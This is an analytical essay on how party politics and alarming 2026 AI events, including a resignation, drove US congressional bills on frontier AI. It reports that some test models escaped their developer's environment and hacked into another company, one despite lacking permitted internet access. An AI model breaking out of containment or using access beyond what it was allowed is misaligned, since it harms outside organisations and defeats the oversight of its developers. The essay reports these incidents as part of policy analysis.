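A party can deliver more votes than persuasion can. Suppose a chamber has 60 members from the majority party and 40 from the minority. When neither party has a position on an AI bill, a campaign can persuade 40% of members, which gives the bill 40 votes. Suppose also that if a party adopts the bill, 90% of its members and 5% of the other party's members vote for it. The bill would then get 56 votes if the majority party adopted it.

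| Illustrative chamber of 100 | Majority party votes | Minority party votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party takes a position | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Majority party adopts the bill | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| Minority party adopts the bill | 3 | 36 | 39 |

The majority party's support is enough to pass a bill that would otherwise fail, without any new argument about AI. It also provides sponsors who control committees and floor time, which supporters of AI bills lacked in 2026. But if the minority party adopts the bill, the campaign for it does no better than before, and the majority's leaders have a reason to keep it off the floor.

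Persuasion is much harder in a party that opposes the bill. Zelizer's briefings worked best on members who already tended to support the sponsor. A member who needs to stay loyal to party leaders may believe a warning but still vote no. Climate policy has divided the parties for years, and even two major hurricanes within weeks of each other did not change most congressional Republicans' positions.

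Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. An AI safety bill that only Democrats support could therefore pass the House and still fail to become law. Campaigners who want a law in that Congress have good reason to look for Republicans whose colleagues follow them on technology, especially those who still cosponsor bills with Democrats.

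## What did the alarming events of 2026 change?

Party loyalty makes many votes predictable, but a sudden event can get the attention of members of both parties at once. In 2026 Congress learned that one developer considered its model too good at hacking for general release, that test models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that some AI researchers thought the technology they were building might kill everyone. Members responded with letters, inquiries and bills. By early December they had written stronger bills on frontier AI than any before, but had passed none of them.

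### Why some disasters lead to laws

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Officials and established lobbies usually hear of a problem first and can decide how to present it, but a focusing event takes away that advantage.

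Geologists and engineers had spent years working on earthquake research and building standards, and they used each new earthquake to argue for more of both. Hurricanes also did enormous damage, but no comparable group was ready to do the same after them, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

An alarming event can make it much harder for legislators to defend a deadlock over an existing proposal, as the Exxon Valdez oil spill did. Congress had argued for about 14 years over a general law on liability for spills, and one of the main obstacles was whether it should override stricter state laws. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let the states keep their own rules.

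People can draw different conclusions from the same well-known event. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, opponents of nuclear power said it proved that reactors were dangerous, while the industry pointed out that the containment building had held.

### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but progress then slowed. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

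The discovery of the ozone hole probably helped, but governments had signed a framework treaty two months before it became public, so they already had a forum and some proposals. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had left the hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause.

AI incidents are unlike the ozone hole in several ways, though campaigners sometimes hope that one will prompt action as the hole did. The hole was the damage that scientists feared, and anyone with the right instrument could measure it again the next spring. A model that breaks into a company's computers shows that its developer failed to contain it, but this does not measure the chance of extinction, and the developer can fix the flaw and say that the problem is solved. CFCs were also a small part of their makers' business, and the same companies could sell substitutes,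 whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop AI developers from pursuing what several of them describe as their main goal.

### April to June: Mythos and a draft bill

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Many members openly worried about the model at a House subcommittee roundtable on AI on 16 April, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would adopt sensible rules in time.

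Members at the roundtable also raised chatbots in government offices, fake pornography and the energy AI uses. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, admired one company's automated factories and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Mythos gave members a current example of loss of control, which members of both parties had already asked about at the June 2025 hearing on China. In May, 35 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, signed a letter.

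Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft of their Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) places the draft soon after a new safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security. Mythos, the prospect of another state law, or both may have hurried the sponsors.

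### July and August: a test model breaks into another company

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). At least one of the models was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own.

The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its sponsors had been revising their draft since 4 June, seven weeks earlier. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the only one of the six sponsors to mention the incident was Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican. She said that a model had broken out of its developer's test environment and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed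 doors". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" but did not say what had prompted the warning.

Outside groups had more influence on the bill's text than the incident could have had in two days. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because it would have overridden too many state laws. The sponsors narrowed the override to catastrophic risks, and the group then backed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan is a sponsor describing her own success, though the group's change of position is public.

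Organised groups also quickly used the incident. Public Citizen (2026) hosted a letter on 29 July that urged Congress to act before a worse disaster forced it to. Two days later, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how carefully OpenAI secured and monitored its tests. They also noted that Hugging Face had detected and disrupted the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. As with Three Mile Island, worried legislators could point to the escape, while calmer ones could point to the victim's successful defences.

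On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for immediate hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. All 19 signatories were Democrats. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine", then discussed AI's threat to jobs. At least three of them, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Jennifer McClellan, were already sponsoring other bills on AI, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). A fourth, Yassamin Ansari, had spoken at the April roundtable.

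Rep. Greg Casar also wrote to OpenAI. A follow-up letter from his office called the company's 31 August reply "insufficient", partly because OpenAI had not released its logs of the incident. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions for a planned Senate subcommittee investigation and gave the company until 1 October to answer, LaCasse reports. Hawley called the test that led to the attack "reckless".

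### September: a resignation and a closed briefing

In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale.

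Coxon and Hubinger mostly told Congress what researchers had been saying for years, but they had a larger audience. The resignation fits Birkland's definition less well than the July incident does, because it revealed an opinion rather than a new harm.

Coxon's resignation may have sped up work on a Senate AI safety bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, but it did not start that work. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) wrote that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, but described the bill as already in the works. AI companies and campaigners were by then commenting on a draft. Aides told Roll Call that the bill also built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). LaCasse cites Gold's report but goes further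 than it does, writing that the resignation largely motivated the bill.

Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the July incident. A private meeting is a better setting for persuasion than a televised hearing, because senators can admit ignorance or change their minds without the public watching. But it leaves no transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether it persuaded anyone.

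In September, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders already wanted to restrict AI, but this bill went further than his earlier one with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would have stopped the construction of AI data centres until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, among other conditions.

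Other members used the attention to promote their existing bills. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal testing programme. They wrote that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, Solender reports. Ted Lieu promoted a bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the government order shutdowns. Lieu had previously wanted to know which specific harm a law would prevent, and the July incident was one possible example.

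Republican leaders were less concerned. Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September, only days after the resignation.

### How the Senate talks stalled

On 10 September the senators' bill looked as if it might appear within a week. The next day Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns about it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable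 steps to prevent harm.

*Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reports two obstacles that Thune described. The draft let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, while Democrats wanted to make testing compulsory. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write rules for AI, and Thune feared this would give the executive too much power. He said he believed the threats were real and that some people were "doing a lot of fear mongering".

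The senators thus agreed that there was a danger but disagreed over who should have the power to deal with it. The events had not changed that disagreement, because a hacking incident does not show whether the Commerce Department would use its powers well.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a smaller measure, a kill switch that companies would control themselves, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms. On the same day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers in urging Senate leaders to adopt binding safety standards set by the government, require independent audits and avoid weakening strong state laws. Birkland's theory requires a ready proposal, and there were several,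 but they conflicted.

By 29 September the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up a bill before the election. The same day, Trump and AI company leaders signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to *GOP's lost week* (Nichols, 2026), Thune welcomed it as a step in the right direction but still wanted to put some protections into law. His Republican colleagues were divided. John Hoeven of North Dakota said that AI needed laws like any other industry, while Ron Johnson of Wisconsin doubted that Congress would write good ones.

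The senators came close to a deal again in October. It went on hold after Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions and pushed for companies to disclose risks publicly, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by the news service Newsquawk (2026). Anthropic, whose researchers had caused much of September's alarm, had helped to delay one of the main responses to it, though it objected to particular powers and not to regulation as such.

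### Three bills in December

The bills on offer by 4 December were much stronger than those of the summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
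|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Compliance with government safety standards |

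The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal AI centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would not apply until July 2028. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

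The December draft matches the July incident more closely than the original FRONTIER Act did. OpenAI's models escaped during testing, before any release, and under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. Campaigners had asked for the same thing in their September letter, citing the incidents. The events may therefore have influenced what legislators thought a law should cover, although they did not lead to one.

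None of the three bills is law, and Hashim and colleagues did not include the Thune–Klobuchar bill in their count. The executive branch moved faster. By December, less than three months after the president had called the danger a hoax, a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's bill would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

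### Who wrote the proposals before the alarm?

Most of what members promoted after the events already existed in some form.

| Proposal | Before the event that drew attention to it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme | Bill introduced in 2025 | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote in September |
| Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Similar bill cleared committee in the previous Congress | Talks sped up, then stalled |
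| FRONTIER Act | Public draft on 4 June | Introduced on 23 July, later revised |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders had a bill to halt data centres | Introduced in September |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | New texts | Published around the start of December |

This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, and it means the events contributed little to the ideas behind the FRONTIER Act or the Senate bill. The events are more likely to have influenced the ideas in the two December texts, though the sponsors may have started work on those before the events.

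### Did the events persuade anyone new?

If the events changed legislators' beliefs, members who had paid little attention to frontier AI should have started acting on it. If the events mainly gave members who were already convinced an opportunity to press their case, those members should have spoken about it more.

| Member | Earlier record on AI | After the events |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican) | Sponsored a bill to test frontier models | Questioned OpenAI and pressed for a vote |
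| Lieu (Democrat) | Signed a statement on extinction | Promoted the kill-switch bill |
| Beyer (Democrat) | Spoke publicly about catastrophic risk | Helped write the SAFE AI Act |
| Casar (Democrat) | Sponsored a bill on AI in prices and wages | Sought hearings and a ban on superintelligence |
| Schiff (Democrat) | Sponsored a bill on AI in political advertising | Wrote a licensing bill for frontier models |
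| Houchin (Republican) | Sponsored a bill on chatbots and children | Cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, citing the incident |
| Cruz (Republican) | Led the attempt to stop state AI laws | Negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks |

Hawley, Lieu and Beyer were already worried, so the events gave them an opportunity to act. The other four had worked on different AI issues and now took up frontier models, which is some evidence that the events increased the number of concerned members. But Houchin may have agreed to cosponsor the bill before OpenAI's disclosure, and Cruz said his interest was in biological and nuclear threats, a narrower concern than loss of control. The table also includes only members who acted, so it doesn't show how many of the other 528 heard the same news and did nothing.

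Republican sponsorship, however, suggests that the incidents did not persuade many Republicans. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors were Republicans. The revised version had no Republican sponsors in early December, though Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, and Maloy was the only Republican sponsoring any of the three bills. Overriding stronger state laws had given some Republicans a reason to support a federal law. The new bills no longer do this, which may partly explain the drop in sponsorship.

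A better test would need a comparison group, like the one in the hurricane study by Gagliarducci and colleagues. But every member of Congress heard about the July incident at about the same time, and no district obviously suffered more than the others. Researchers could still compare each member's speeches and cosponsorships in the weeks before and after each event, but they could not be sure that the event caused any difference.

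### Voters and companies in the same months

Axios noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres when Coxon resigned. Bill Foster, who supports a select committee on AI, said AI was often the top issue voters raised with him. After the midterms, Sanders said senators were "beginning to wake up" and mentioned the election at the same time, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The strong December bills followed both the incidents and a Democratic victory, so their timing is consistent with either cause.

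Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican who had cast the only vote to keep the 2025 ban on state AI laws, was retiring, so he did not have to worry about re-election. He rejected Trump's claim of a hoax in September but still wanted regulation to begin with the industry. He seems to have taken the warnings seriously without changing his general approach. One senator cannot settle the question, but retiring members are a good group to study.

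The effect of lobbying is even harder to separate from that of the events. OpenAI appealed for national rules the same week that Coxon resigned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned Thune about AI safety before making his own public warning that month, and met him in Thune's Senate office at the end of the month. When Thune said that the threats were real, he could have been responding to the July incident, the researchers or Amodei, or drawing on his own earlier work on the subject.

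Many AI incidents become public only if a company detects and reports them. Anthropic took months to detect its own three incidents, according to Casar and colleagues. A law that required developers to report incidents promptly, as the FRONTIER Act would, could therefore give Congress more alarming events to react to and companies less control over when Congress learns of them.
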